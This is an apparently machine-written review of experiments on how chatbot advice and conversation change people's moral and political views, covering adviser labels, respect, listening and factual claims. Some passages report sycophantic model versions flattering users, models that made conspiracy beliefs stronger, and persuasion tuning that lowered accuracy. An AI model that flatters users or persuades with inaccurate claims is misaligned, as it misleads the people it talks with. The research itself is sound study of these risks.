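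In the study that varied the reasons, 663 people in the United Kingdom answered a moral dilemma, then tried out "AdviceAI", which was actually GPT-4o. They then read advice, supposedly from AdviceAI, that always favoured the selfish option, and answered again. One group read sensible reasons, such as that the extra money could pay for education and that the uncle would understand. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. A third read nonsensical reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels predict a good outcome.

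| Reasons given | Move towards the selfish option (points) | In SDs of the first ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | about 10 | 0.31 |
| None | 7 | 0.22 |
| Absurd | −7 | −0.22 |

Landes and colleagues' results are less decisive than their conclusion that sensible reasons were no more persuasive than none. The 10-point figure follows from the average they report for the sensible and bare versions combined. It implies a difference of about 3 points between the two, with a confidence interval from roughly −1 to 7. Sensible reasons may have added nothing, or may have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. Krügel and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that arguments add little.

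Absurd reasons pushed people away from the advice, so participants were at least reading it. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. No group answered twice without advice, so drift in people's answers could have made the effect of absurd reasons look larger or smaller than it was. But drift can't explain the 14-point difference between absurd reasons and no reasons, because it would affect both groups.

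Participants who read sensible reasons were also more likely than those who read none to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their ratings moved hardly any further. This suggests that such reports, like the novelty ratings in Allen and Caviola's study, are a poor guide to what changed people's minds.

### Does the adviser's reputation matter?

Landes and colleagues began with 189 people and six everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but they attributed it to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy" in half of the conditions. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, whichever adviser they thought had written it.

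This is weak evidence that trust makes no difference. The confidence interval for the difference between the advisers' effects is about 22 points wide, so one could have been far more persuasive than the other. Participants also rated the philosopher as only 6.5 points more reliable than ChatGPT on a 100-point scale, and such a small difference in trust might not produce a detectable difference in persuasion.

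Their next study, with 490 people, created a much larger gap. Participants asked AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing. It gave some of them useful answers, but the researchers had instructed it to be useless to others. For example, when one person asked about teammates not doing their share, it suggested interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. Everyone then read competent advice about a dilemma they had already judged.

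| Earlier advice from AdviceAI | Shift after selfish advice | Shift after altruistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 18 points | 6 points |
| Useless | 18 points | 11 points |

Giving nonsense advice earlier did not make AdviceAI detectably less persuasive. After the competent advice, people's rating of the useless version rose from −33 to about 1, so they seem to have judged each answer largely on its own. The size of the shifts is less reliable, because the researchers had deliberately picked two dilemmas on which advice had worked well in the first study. When Landes and colleagues reused the same selfish advice to compare kinds of reasons, it moved people only about 10 points.

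### Telling people they face a human

Some experiments let participants argue back, which a written recommendation doesn't allow. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, in which participants debated a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Their opponent was always a language model that took the opposite side, but the researchers told some participants it was a person. Participants who believed they were debating an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were debating a person.

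Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in objecting to a machine, and that somebody who doesn't voice objections may lose some of their resistance. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it held no real opinions or had a fixed position. The random assignment shows that the label changed how far people moved, but not that arguing less was the reason, since people who are already coming round to a view also have less to object to. It's also unclear whether the result extends to moral convictions, because a person who thinks kidney sales are exploitation might object just as strongly to a machine.

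*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested beliefs that people cared more about. In the study, 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held, then discussed it with GPT-4o for two rounds. Some read that they were talking to an AI and others to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert labels.

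Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote something that clearly showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI. The researchers conclude that the chatbot succeeds because of its facts and evidence, but they varied only the label and the tone, and every participant heard facts. The experiment rules out the idea that the chatbot persuades only because people know it is a machine. Separate experiments that vary the content provide better evidence that information drives such changes, although the information need not be true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that models could strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them.

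In Ballot and colleagues' study of Covid-19 conspiracy theories, which used almost the same procedure, the supposed human was 5.9 points more persuasive (confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). People who knew they were debating an AI reported slightly more counterarguing, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because of the health topic and public opinion of chatbots, which may have worsened between the two studies. The difference could also come from their removal of 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in the group told they were. If the people who believed the label were also easier to persuade, the label would look more effective than it was. The team found no difference in age, education or initial belief between the people they removed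 and those they kept, but they did not measure gullibility.

*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a policy message as written by an AI or by a human expert did not change its influence, although most participants believed the label.

People seem to respond to information about a speaker's motives. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the strongest warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, but it lowered general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. People may discount what a chatbot says on a subject where they suspect it of bias, while keeping much the same opinion of chatbots in general.

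*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), but the results varied far more than chance would explain. The models and humans also gave different messages, so better arguments from one could have offset participants' preference for the other as a speaker. The topics were mostly politics and health, and none was a moral dilemma, so the average gives only indirect evidence about moral persuasion.

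### Deference or conviction?

Landes and colleagues interpret their results as deference, but it would be an unusual kind. People take a physicist's word about states of matter because the physicist seems to know the subject. If people deferred to AdviceAI for that reason, they should have paid less attention to it after it recommended potted plants. Landes and colleagues therefore favour a possibility raised by Tamura and colleagues, that people quickly check advice for obvious faults and so accept a bare recommendation but reject one with absurd reasons.

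Participants may also have supplied the missing reasons themselves, an explanation that fits at least as well. The bare recommendation was to sell the laptop "for more money", and the restatement that followed mentioned the $300 offer. The sensible version was mostly about the same extra money. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, the question put to ChatGPT already mentioned that the sacrifice would save five people. Someone who reads that pushing the stranger is right, and then thinks that five lives matter more than one, has changed their mind for a reason, even though the adviser didn't state it.

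If readers fill in the reasons themselves, the adviser's record would plausibly matter little, because they would be relying on their own thinking. Absurd reasons could make the advice less persuasive by distracting readers from better ones. Researchers could test this by asking half the participants to list the best reasons on both sides before they read a verdict given without reasons. If the verdict works by bringing reasons to mind, it should have less effect on people who have just written them down, whereas listing reasons first should make less difference if people are deferring to the adviser.

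Researchers could also show some participants that a coin toss had chosen the verdict. People who defer to a chatbot's judgement have no reason to defer to a coin, but people who want a quick way out of a dilemma, as Krügel and colleagues suggest, might follow either.

Both explanations are more plausible for an unfamiliar dilemma than for a settled view. Few people have a firm position on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save others, and Krügel and colleagues' participants hadn't answered the question before they read the advice. Someone who has eaten meat for 40 years already knows that many people think it is wrong, so learning that a chatbot agrees with them adds little. Landes and colleagues note that it would be odd to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. To change a view like that, a chatbot probably has to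 answer the person's own reasons, as it did in Boissin and colleagues' study.

Format may matter for the same reason. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed model, topic and format together, language models' performance relative to human persuaders was 0.49 standard deviations higher in conversations than in single messages. They warn that this analysis may fit chance patterns because it estimates several effects from only 12 comparisons.

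The evidence for deference therefore applies most directly to studies such as Lyu and colleagues', in which people judged each dilemma immediately after hearing a model's view of it. It is much less informative about why people changed their minds about meat or transgender rights. Testing for deference on those subjects would require a group that heard the chatbot's conclusion without its arguments.

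### Could people follow bare advice to please the researchers?

A demand effect could also explain these results. Participants can still guess from a bare verdict which answer the researchers want, and those who are trying to help would give that answer whoever the adviser was said to be. Participants in the two experiments on bare advice did not have to give anything up to agree with it.

The footbridge effects are probably too large to be explained by experimenter demand alone. The gaps between people advised to push and people advised not to are equivalent to roughly 1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for de Quidt and colleagues' strong messages. But participants in those economics tasks often had money at stake, and a hypothetical judgement may be easier to change.

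In Landes and colleagues' study, the bare recommendation shifted people's judgments by only 0.22 standard deviations, an effect that could come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The cover story makes this less likely. The researchers asked for help rating AdviceAI in order to improve it, which gave participants little idea of how they were supposed to feel about selling a laptop. People who had just received useless advice from AdviceAI also had little reason to think anyone hoped they would follow its advice, yet their judgments shifted as much as the others'.

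An earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues provides some evidence about whether participants knew they were changing their answers. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of them said that ChatGPT's advice hadn't influenced their answers, although those answers tended to agree with it. The researchers also asked what people would have said without the advice. Even these answers differed with the advice people had read, one of the team told the University of Southern Denmark. Somebody who had knowingly changed an answer to be helpful could have given their real view when asked this, but might have kept up the pretence because admitting it would have defeated its purpose.

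## Experiments that change how the model treats people

When researchers withhold a model's arguments or change its name, they don't vary how it treats people. In Allen and Caviola's study, the people who felt most respected and best understood also changed their ratings most. Good treatment may persuade people, or people who have been persuaded may just remember the conversation more kindly. To find out, researchers have to vary the treatment, and they first did so with human persuaders.

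### Doorstep conversations

Deep canvassing, the model for Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot, got its reputation from Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). The experiment involved 56 canvassers, 501 voters in South Florida and conversations of about ten minutes. Canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times others had judged them for being different. The researchers found a lasting fall in prejudice. They also found more support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had heard arguments against the law.

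Broockman and Kalla did not vary the parts of the conversation, so they couldn't tell which one mattered. They later acknowledged that basic information about who transgender people are might have produced the effect.

Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, tried to identify which part of a conversation changes people's attitudes. In 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California visited voters to talk about unauthorised immigrants. The full conversation averaged 11 minutes. Canvassers asked for the voter's view without judging it, talked about immigrants they knew, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. A shortened version, averaging 5 minutes, left out the exchange of stories. A placebo group had a one-minute conversation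 about something else.

The full conversation increased support for welcoming policies by 0.09 standard deviations and reduced prejudice by 0.07, averaged over surveys taken from one week to several months later. These figures include people who ended the conversation almost at once, so the effect on those who stayed was larger. The shortened conversation had no detectable effect. The researchers presented the surveys as unrelated to the canvassing and found no sign that anyone suspected a link, which makes a demand effect unlikely.

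This result does not isolate the effect of listening, though people often cite it as evidence for listening. The shortened conversation lacked both the stories and the non-judgemental exchange around them, and it was less than half as long. In a further experiment, on transgender rights, some canvassers showed voters a video of a stranger's story instead of telling their own or asking for the voter's. This also reduced prejudice, which suggests that the stories mattered more than the chance to be heard.

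Yeomans and colleagues (2020) studied conversational receptiveness, a style in which speakers hedge their claims, acknowledge the other person's points and avoid flatly contradicting them. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports that when someone who disagreed with them used this style, people thought better of that person and began to write more receptively themselves. Neither finding shows that anyone changed their view of the issue.

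Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested the effects of listening and storytelling separately. Professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers decided at random whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser would practise attentive, non-judgemental listening. Participants therefore got both, one or neither.

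The special listening made participants view the canvasser more favourably and think more about the conversation, but it did not make them easier to persuade. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, with lasting effects, and it was just as effective without the special listening. *Harmony in Political Discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that good listening made people more open to political opponents but left their political attitudes unchanged.

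One reason for caution is that persuading with a story may depend less on treating the listener well than persuading with an argument does. Kalla and Broockman explain that listeners find stories less manipulative and harder to dispute. Chatbots mostly argue, and good treatment might help more when the listener is looking for objections.

### A firm chatbot and an accepting one

Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 American adults. Participants gave their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each participant's most extreme view. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and each had to send at least six messages.

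The firm chatbot had instructions to avoid receptive language, while the accepting one was told to use it and to end each message with the kind of question a good listener would ask. People in the control group talked about their experience with firefighters. The researchers measured extremity as the distance between a person's answer and the middle of an 11-point scale. They also asked how warmly participants felt towards a person who disagreed with them on the issue, and whether such a person was, for example, selfish or intelligent.

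The table combines the two experiments, in standardised units. The two approximate figures come from subtracting one published comparison from another.

| Comparison | Less extreme view of the issue | Warmer feelings towards opponents | Better opinion of opponents' character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting chatbot and control | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Firm chatbot and control | 0.28 | about −0.3 | about 0 |
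| Accepting chatbot and firm chatbot | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The two chatbots moderated people's views about equally. Hruschka and Appel report the difference between them as −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.20. That interval is centred on +0.04, so one of the signs is presumably a misprint. Either way, one chatbot could have an advantage of up to about 0.2. That would be most of the accepting chatbot's total effect, so the experiments don't prove that manner is irrelevant. In the first experiment alone, the researchers detected no difference in attitude change between the groups, even between people who heard arguments and people who talked about firefighters.

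The result is informative because people experienced the two chatbots very differently. In the second experiment, ratings of how well the chatbot listened differed by 3.5 standard deviations. Among Allen and Caviola's participants, each additional standard deviation of perceived understanding was associated with about 0.3 standard deviations more attitude change. If that relationship were entirely causal, and held for political issues and for perceived listening, a gap of 3.5 would add about one standard deviation of attitude change. Hruschka and Appel's interval includes effects of at most a fifth of that size.

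Alternatively, the accepting chatbot's manner may have helped, but its hedging weakened its case. A chatbot that says gun laws might save some lives gives people less reason to change their minds than one that says they do. Consistent with this explanation, Hruschka and Appel found that the accepting chatbot made people readier to admit they might be wrong about the issue, and that people who became readier to admit this also moderated their views slightly more. But the researchers didn't assign that readiness at random, so people may equally have admitted they could be wrong because the arguments had already changed their views.

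Because both chatbots argued for the same side, any demand effect should largely cancel out of the comparison between them.

### Tailored messages and conversations

A chatbot can also show understanding by fitting its case to the person or by letting them reply. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the place of teachers' political views in schools (1,819). They compared four approaches:

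- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case;
- a six-turn motivational interview, a technique from counselling in which the questioner helps people find their own reasons to change.

The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order. Instead, the first three approaches did about equally well, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. All the approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except the interview on immigration, which had no clear effect.

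Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. They might therefore miss a smaller benefit from tailoring, even one that matters relative to effects this small. For example, if a generic message moved people 3 points, a tailored one could move them almost 4.5.

The motivational interview is the closest of the four to pure listening, but it can't show what listening adds to an argument, because the model gave hardly any arguments. The researchers compared the texts and found that interviews meant to make people more liberal looked much like those meant to make them more conservative. Participants may therefore have had less idea which answer the researchers wanted, and this smaller demand effect may be part of why the interview looks weak.

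### Polite chatbots and persuaded voters

The best-known evidence in favour of politeness comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In the main experiment, before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their preferences moved by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then classified the conversations by 27 persuasion strategies and found that politeness and the use of facts were associated with larger shifts.

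In the *Peer Review File* published by the journal, one anonymous referee objected that the evidence about the models' strategies was correlational, because the team had only observed which ones they used. Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that the researchers had told the models to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". The models' politeness was therefore unsurprising, and because they all had the same instruction, there can't have been many rude conversations to compare with the polite ones.

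Even the differences that remained are hard to interpret, because a model tends to match the tone of the person it is talking to. Friendly participants may have received the friendliest replies and also been the most willing to reconsider. The same problem affects Crabtree and colleagues' finding about matching the chatbot's moral themes to people's values.

Lin and colleagues' own follow-up shows that such a correlation can be misleading. In the American conversations, replies that responded to the person's own arguments strongly predicted persuasion. But when the researchers told the model to personalise much less, in an experiment before Poland's 2025 presidential election, its persuasiveness did not change significantly. The two results come from different countries, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, personalisation had looked at least as promising as politeness before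 the researchers varied it. They did not vary politeness, and in their reply to the referees they called for future work on it.

### What a rating of respect measures

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer some evidence that participants who give a chatbot 7 out of 7 for respect may just be pleased that it agreed with them, not judging its courtesy. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them, by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, while remaining respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to validate the user, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth had no special instructions.

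The instructions had a large effect. In one test, the researchers gave each version two opposing accounts of the same personal conflict. In 63% of cases, the strongly sycophantic version told both sides they weren't at fault, compared with 19% for the objective version.

Two hundred people then discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, although the objective version had explicit instructions to be respectful. Naveed and Fain note that they didn't vary agreement and tone separately. The objective version may have sounded colder, or people may have felt that disagreement was itself a little disrespectful.

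The higher-rated versions did not change people's opinions more often. People changed their answer in 36% to 39% of discussions with each version. But with the objective version, opinions became more extreme in 19% of discussions and changed in some other way in about 17%, compared with about 28% and 9% for the version with no special instructions. These are raw percentages from a small study, but they suggest that the objective version, which people found least respectful, did the most to moderate their views.

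If raters mistake agreement for respect, persuading people can raise a chatbot's respect rating even if its manner doesn't change. A chatbot that argues against eating meat has to contradict someone who defends it. Once that person starts to concede points, the chatbot can agree with them and praise their open-mindedness. The people whose views change most will therefore have had the most agreeable conversations.

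A causal diagram helps to keep the possibilities apart. An arrow means that the thing on the left influences the thing on the right:

- chatbot's manner → perceived respect → attitude;
- attitude → perceived respect;
- participant's good nature → perceived respect, and also → attitude;
- chatbot's manner → strength of its case → attitude.

Only the first line describes persuasion by respect, but the second and third would also make respect ratings rise and fall with attitude change. Randomly assigning the chatbot's manner avoids both problems, because neither a participant's good nature nor a later change of mind can influence which chatbot they get. It doesn't solve the problem in the last line, where a gentler chatbot also makes a weaker case.

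The diagram also shows why respect can explain little when nearly everyone reports feeling highly respected. If the placebo group talks with the same courteous model, both groups will feel about equally respected, so respect can't by itself make their attitudes differ. It could still help indirectly, by making people readier to consider an argument that the placebo group never heard. But Hruschka and Appel's firm chatbot moderated views more than a pleasant chat about firefighters did, so people evidently don't need to feel well treated to be persuaded by an argument.

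### Varying respect and understanding separately

Researchers could test whether respect or understanding affects how persuasive a chatbot is on a moral question such as kidney sales. The two usually occur together, but an experiment could separate them by having the chatbot summarize some people's views accurately but curtly, and others' politely but inaccurately.

The model would first draft a reply to the participant. A second instruction would then make the reply courteous or curt and add an opening summary of the participant's view that was either accurate or slightly mistaken, giving four groups. Readers who didn't know the study's purpose would check that the versions made the same points with the same confidence, so that differences in hedging wouldn't affect the results. A fifth group would have a placebo conversation, to measure the total persuasive effect.

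With about 3,200 people in the four main groups, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations from either courtesy or accuracy. Hruschka and Appel had about 300 people per chatbot, so their interval was wide. Participants would rate respect and understanding only after giving their final view on kidney sales, and the researchers would use those ratings only to check that the versions came across as intended. A disguised follow-up would also help, because people may be more willing to oblige a researcher whose chatbot was pleasant.

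The evidence so far suggests that respect and understanding mostly accompany attitude change on an issue and do little to cause it. Santoro and colleagues improved people's impression of a human persuader, and Hruschka and Appel greatly changed people's impression of a chatbot. Neither team detected any gain in persuasion. A modest benefit is still possible, and none of these researchers tested open contempt, which might well put people off.

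All of these experiments concerned political issues. Immigration and gun control have obvious moral stakes, so the result probably also holds for subjects such as transgender rights. It is less certain to hold for digital minds or trolley dilemmas, where people have less of a position to defend. If anything, respect should have even less effect on people with strong moral convictions, given Novak and Skitka's point that dignified treatment rarely gets people to accept outcomes they think are wrong.

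### Feelings about people on the other side

A chatbot's manner seems to matter more for how people feel about their opponents. Hruschka and Appel's accepting chatbot left participants 0.55 standard deviations warmer towards someone who disagreed with them than the firm one did. But more than half of that gap arose because the firm chatbot left people colder than the control group, who chatted about firefighters. In the first experiment, a third chatbot, which was receptive but did not ask the questions a listener would, left people feeling about the same as the control group. Receptive wording may therefore keep people from becoming colder, but making them warmer may take something more, such as showing interest in what they think.

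After talking with the accepting chatbot, participants also expressed somewhat more willingness to talk with a person who held the opposite view (0.29). But in the one test of behaviour, which asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they wrote no more receptively than the other participants did.

Courtesy might change people's feelings about their opponents without changing their views on the issue because a polite defence of gun control is some evidence that its supporters are decent people, but no evidence that the policy works. The evidence is weak when the speaker is a machine, which may explain why the effects on feelings were modest compared with the huge gap in perceived listening. The change in feelings may also be a demand effect, since an accepting chatbot is an example of open-mindedness and participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped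 they would follow it.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* by describing their study as data collection for AI training and revealing its real purpose only at the end. They had 469 Americans either debate a political issue with an adversarial chatbot or discuss it with a collaborative one. Some participants defended their own view and others had to argue against it.

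Among people who defended their own view, the gap between their feelings towards those who agreed and those who disagreed with them shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion, which was not a significant difference. The collaborative discussion did better than the debate (by 0.26) only among people who had to argue against their own view, which participants in persuasion experiments don't normally do. Perhaps Zhu and colleagues' adversarial chatbot was a vigorous but civil opponent, whereas Hruschka and Appel told theirs to avoid every sign of openness.

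Changing someone's view of an issue doesn't reliably improve their view of opponents. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether people on the other side were reasonable and deserved respect. Those ratings rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about schools. The researchers suspect this was because the model often argued for tolerance in those conversations. On immigration, participants moved closer to their opponents' position, but their ratings of those opponents didn't rise significantly.

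An accepting chatbot therefore probably improves people's feelings about their opponents more than a deliberately unreceptive one does, at least for a few minutes. It is much less clear whether it does better than a civil chatbot that argues hard, and neither Hruschka and Appel nor Zhu and colleagues showed that a friendlier style produced lasting warmth. On moral questions, it also matters who people feel warmer toward. Someone who opposes transgender rights could come away from a chat with an accepting chatbot thinking better of those who support such rights, but feeling no differently about transgender people.

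## Experiments that change what the model says

If a chatbot's manner does little to change people's views of an issue, its arguments may do more. Allen and Caviola couldn't settle this with their novelty ratings, but other researchers have randomly assigned the kind of argument each person heard.

### Persuasive arguments theory

The idea that new arguments persuade people comes partly from research on group discussion. When most members of a group lean the same way, talking tends to make their views more extreme. Some psychologists thought people were comparing themselves with the rest of the group and changing their views to keep up. Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein thought people were hearing good arguments they hadn't heard before, an explanation they called persuasive arguments theory.

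In this theory, as Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) set it out in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, an argument's force depends on its validity and its novelty. Validity means how acceptable the listener finds the argument, so a false claim can have high validity if people believe it. Novelty means how unlikely the listener is to have considered it already. In simplified form:

shift = largest possible shift × validity × novelty.

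Suppose a chatbot makes four arguments for legal kidney sales to a nurse who has followed the debate for years and to a student who has hardly thought about it. Each argument has a validity and a novelty score from 0 to 1, and an argument that scores 1 on both moves a listener's rating by 10 points out of 100. The two listeners find the arguments equally valid.

| Argument | Validity | Novelty to nurse | Nurse's shift | Novelty to student | Student's shift |
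|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A market would shorten the waiting list | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| People may do what they like with their own bodies | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The state could buy the kidneys, so poor patients would get them too | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Sellers would enjoy the hospital food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 14 |

The same conversation changes the student's view seven times as much as the nurse's. If the theory is right, a chatbot should change people's views more on questions that few have thought about, such as digital minds, than on meat eating.

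Vinokur and Burnstein tested the theory with arguments about choice dilemmas, in which people advise somebody whether to take a risk. People found arguments that were both valid and novel more persuasive than arguments that were only one or the other. When people then read a set of valid arguments, their attitudes moved toward the side that the novel ones favoured.

Groups that start evenly divided provide another test. If people mainly want to keep up with those who agree with them, discussion should push the two sides further apart. If they respond to arguments, it should bring the sides together, because each has points the other hasn't heard. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, a study of 455 undergraduates, the sides moved closer together, but less so on popular topics, where the arguments were presumably more familiar.

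### Messages, conversations and facts

The largest study of what makes models persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after talking with one of 19 models. The study covered 707 issues. Its reported total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. Conversations with the persuasive models averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

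In the British study, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and its conversation moved them 2.9 points more; for GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but their effects were so much smaller that they might have missed a gain of the same proportion.

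A nine-minute conversation can also fit many more arguments than 200 words of text, so its advantage may not come from the back-and-forth. Part of the effect of talking with GPT-4o lasted a month. Comparing how much of it remained after fact-heavy conversations and after other conversations would help show whether people had retained the reasons.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to draw out people's views before arguing (deep canvassing) or to connect the issue to their values (moral reframing) did worse than models given this basic instruction. Since the models argued for an assigned side under every instruction, participants' wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain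 much of the difference between instructions.

The researchers then tried two kinds of further training. In one, they trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. In the other, the chatbot learned to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. The table compares these methods with other changes.

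| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

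The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them use more fact-checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also make replies longer or more confident, which could account for some of the persuasion.

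Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls these results good news for human rationality because they suggest that models win people over with evidence and argument rather than psychological tricks. The loss of accuracy makes this optimism harder to share. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but listeners persuaded by a false claim were responding to something that only looked like evidence.

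Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have been the cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or well under one extra false claim per conversation. Persuasive arguments theory implies that a convincing liar should do well, because an invented fact is almost certain to be new to the listener, but this experiment added too few false claims to test that.

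### More claims or newer ones?

Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, and people's own reports of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern. Neither measure shows which claims a listener already knew. Suppose somebody has already heard four fifths of the claims a model might make for a policy. A conversation with 5 claims will contain one new claim on average, and a conversation with 25 will contain five. Because the number of new claims rises with the total, a link between the total and persuasion doesn't show which of the two matters.

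The sheer number of facts might also persuade people. A long list can make a position look well supported even to somebody who already knew most of the facts on it, or it can wear down their objections. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness mattered. This counted against a version of persuasive arguments theory that treats an attitude as a weighted average of the arguments a person has in mind. Ten arguments worth 80 points each have the same average as two, so the extra eight should make no difference.

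*Silent minority* describes an experiment that varied novelty more directly. Participants gave their opinion of Donald Trump and read nine pieces of information about his character, six of them negative. They then joined an online chat with people who were secretly working for the researchers and mostly disliked Trump. These people raised either points the participant had just read or points that weren't on the list. The results did not support the theory's premise that the unlisted points would be more persuasive. But participants who followed the news may already have known some of the unlisted points, so the two sets of points may have differed less in novelty than the researchers intended.

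Results from newer models also cast doubt on the idea that more facts persuade better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models either a plain instruction to persuade or the British study's instruction to use facts. In two experiments with 19,145 people, the models argued about the minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, the instruction to use facts gave no advantage, and it seemed to make GPT-5 less persuasive. After subtracting the change in the placebo group, GPT-5 won over about 20% of people with the plain instruction and about 11% with the factual one.

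Chen and colleagues report that the factual instruction helped Claude and Grok, but those gains were small compared with their margins of error. The drop for OpenAI's models is better supported, since it appeared in both experiments. The researchers also had a model rate how heavily each of 4,790 conversations relied on named sources and numbers. These ratings were almost unrelated to how much people's views changed.

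Persuasive arguments theory might explain the conflict with the British results. Many Americans have heard the main facts about the minimum wage and immigration, while people had probably thought less about many of the 707 British issues. But that can't explain why the same instruction had different effects on different models, because they all argued about the same two issues.

A better test would first ask people which arguments from a long list they had already heard. A week later, the model would make either 5 or 15 points, all familiar to that person or all new. Five new points should persuade better than five familiar ones if novelty matters, and 15 familiar points should persuade better than five if quantity matters by itself.

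### Messages that readers thought a person had written

Written messages involve no conversation, so the reader has no chance to feel personally understood. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) had 4,829 Americans read a short message that either supported a policy or covered a neutral topic such as the history of skiing. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote the persuasive messages, though in two of the three experiments ordinary people wrote some of them.

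On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' messages increased support by 3.6 points for a public smoking ban, 1.8 for a ban on assault weapons, and 3.2 on average for four other policies, including a carbon tax. Messages written by people did about as well. Readers of the models' messages also rated the smoking and weapons bans about three points more ethical than the control group did.

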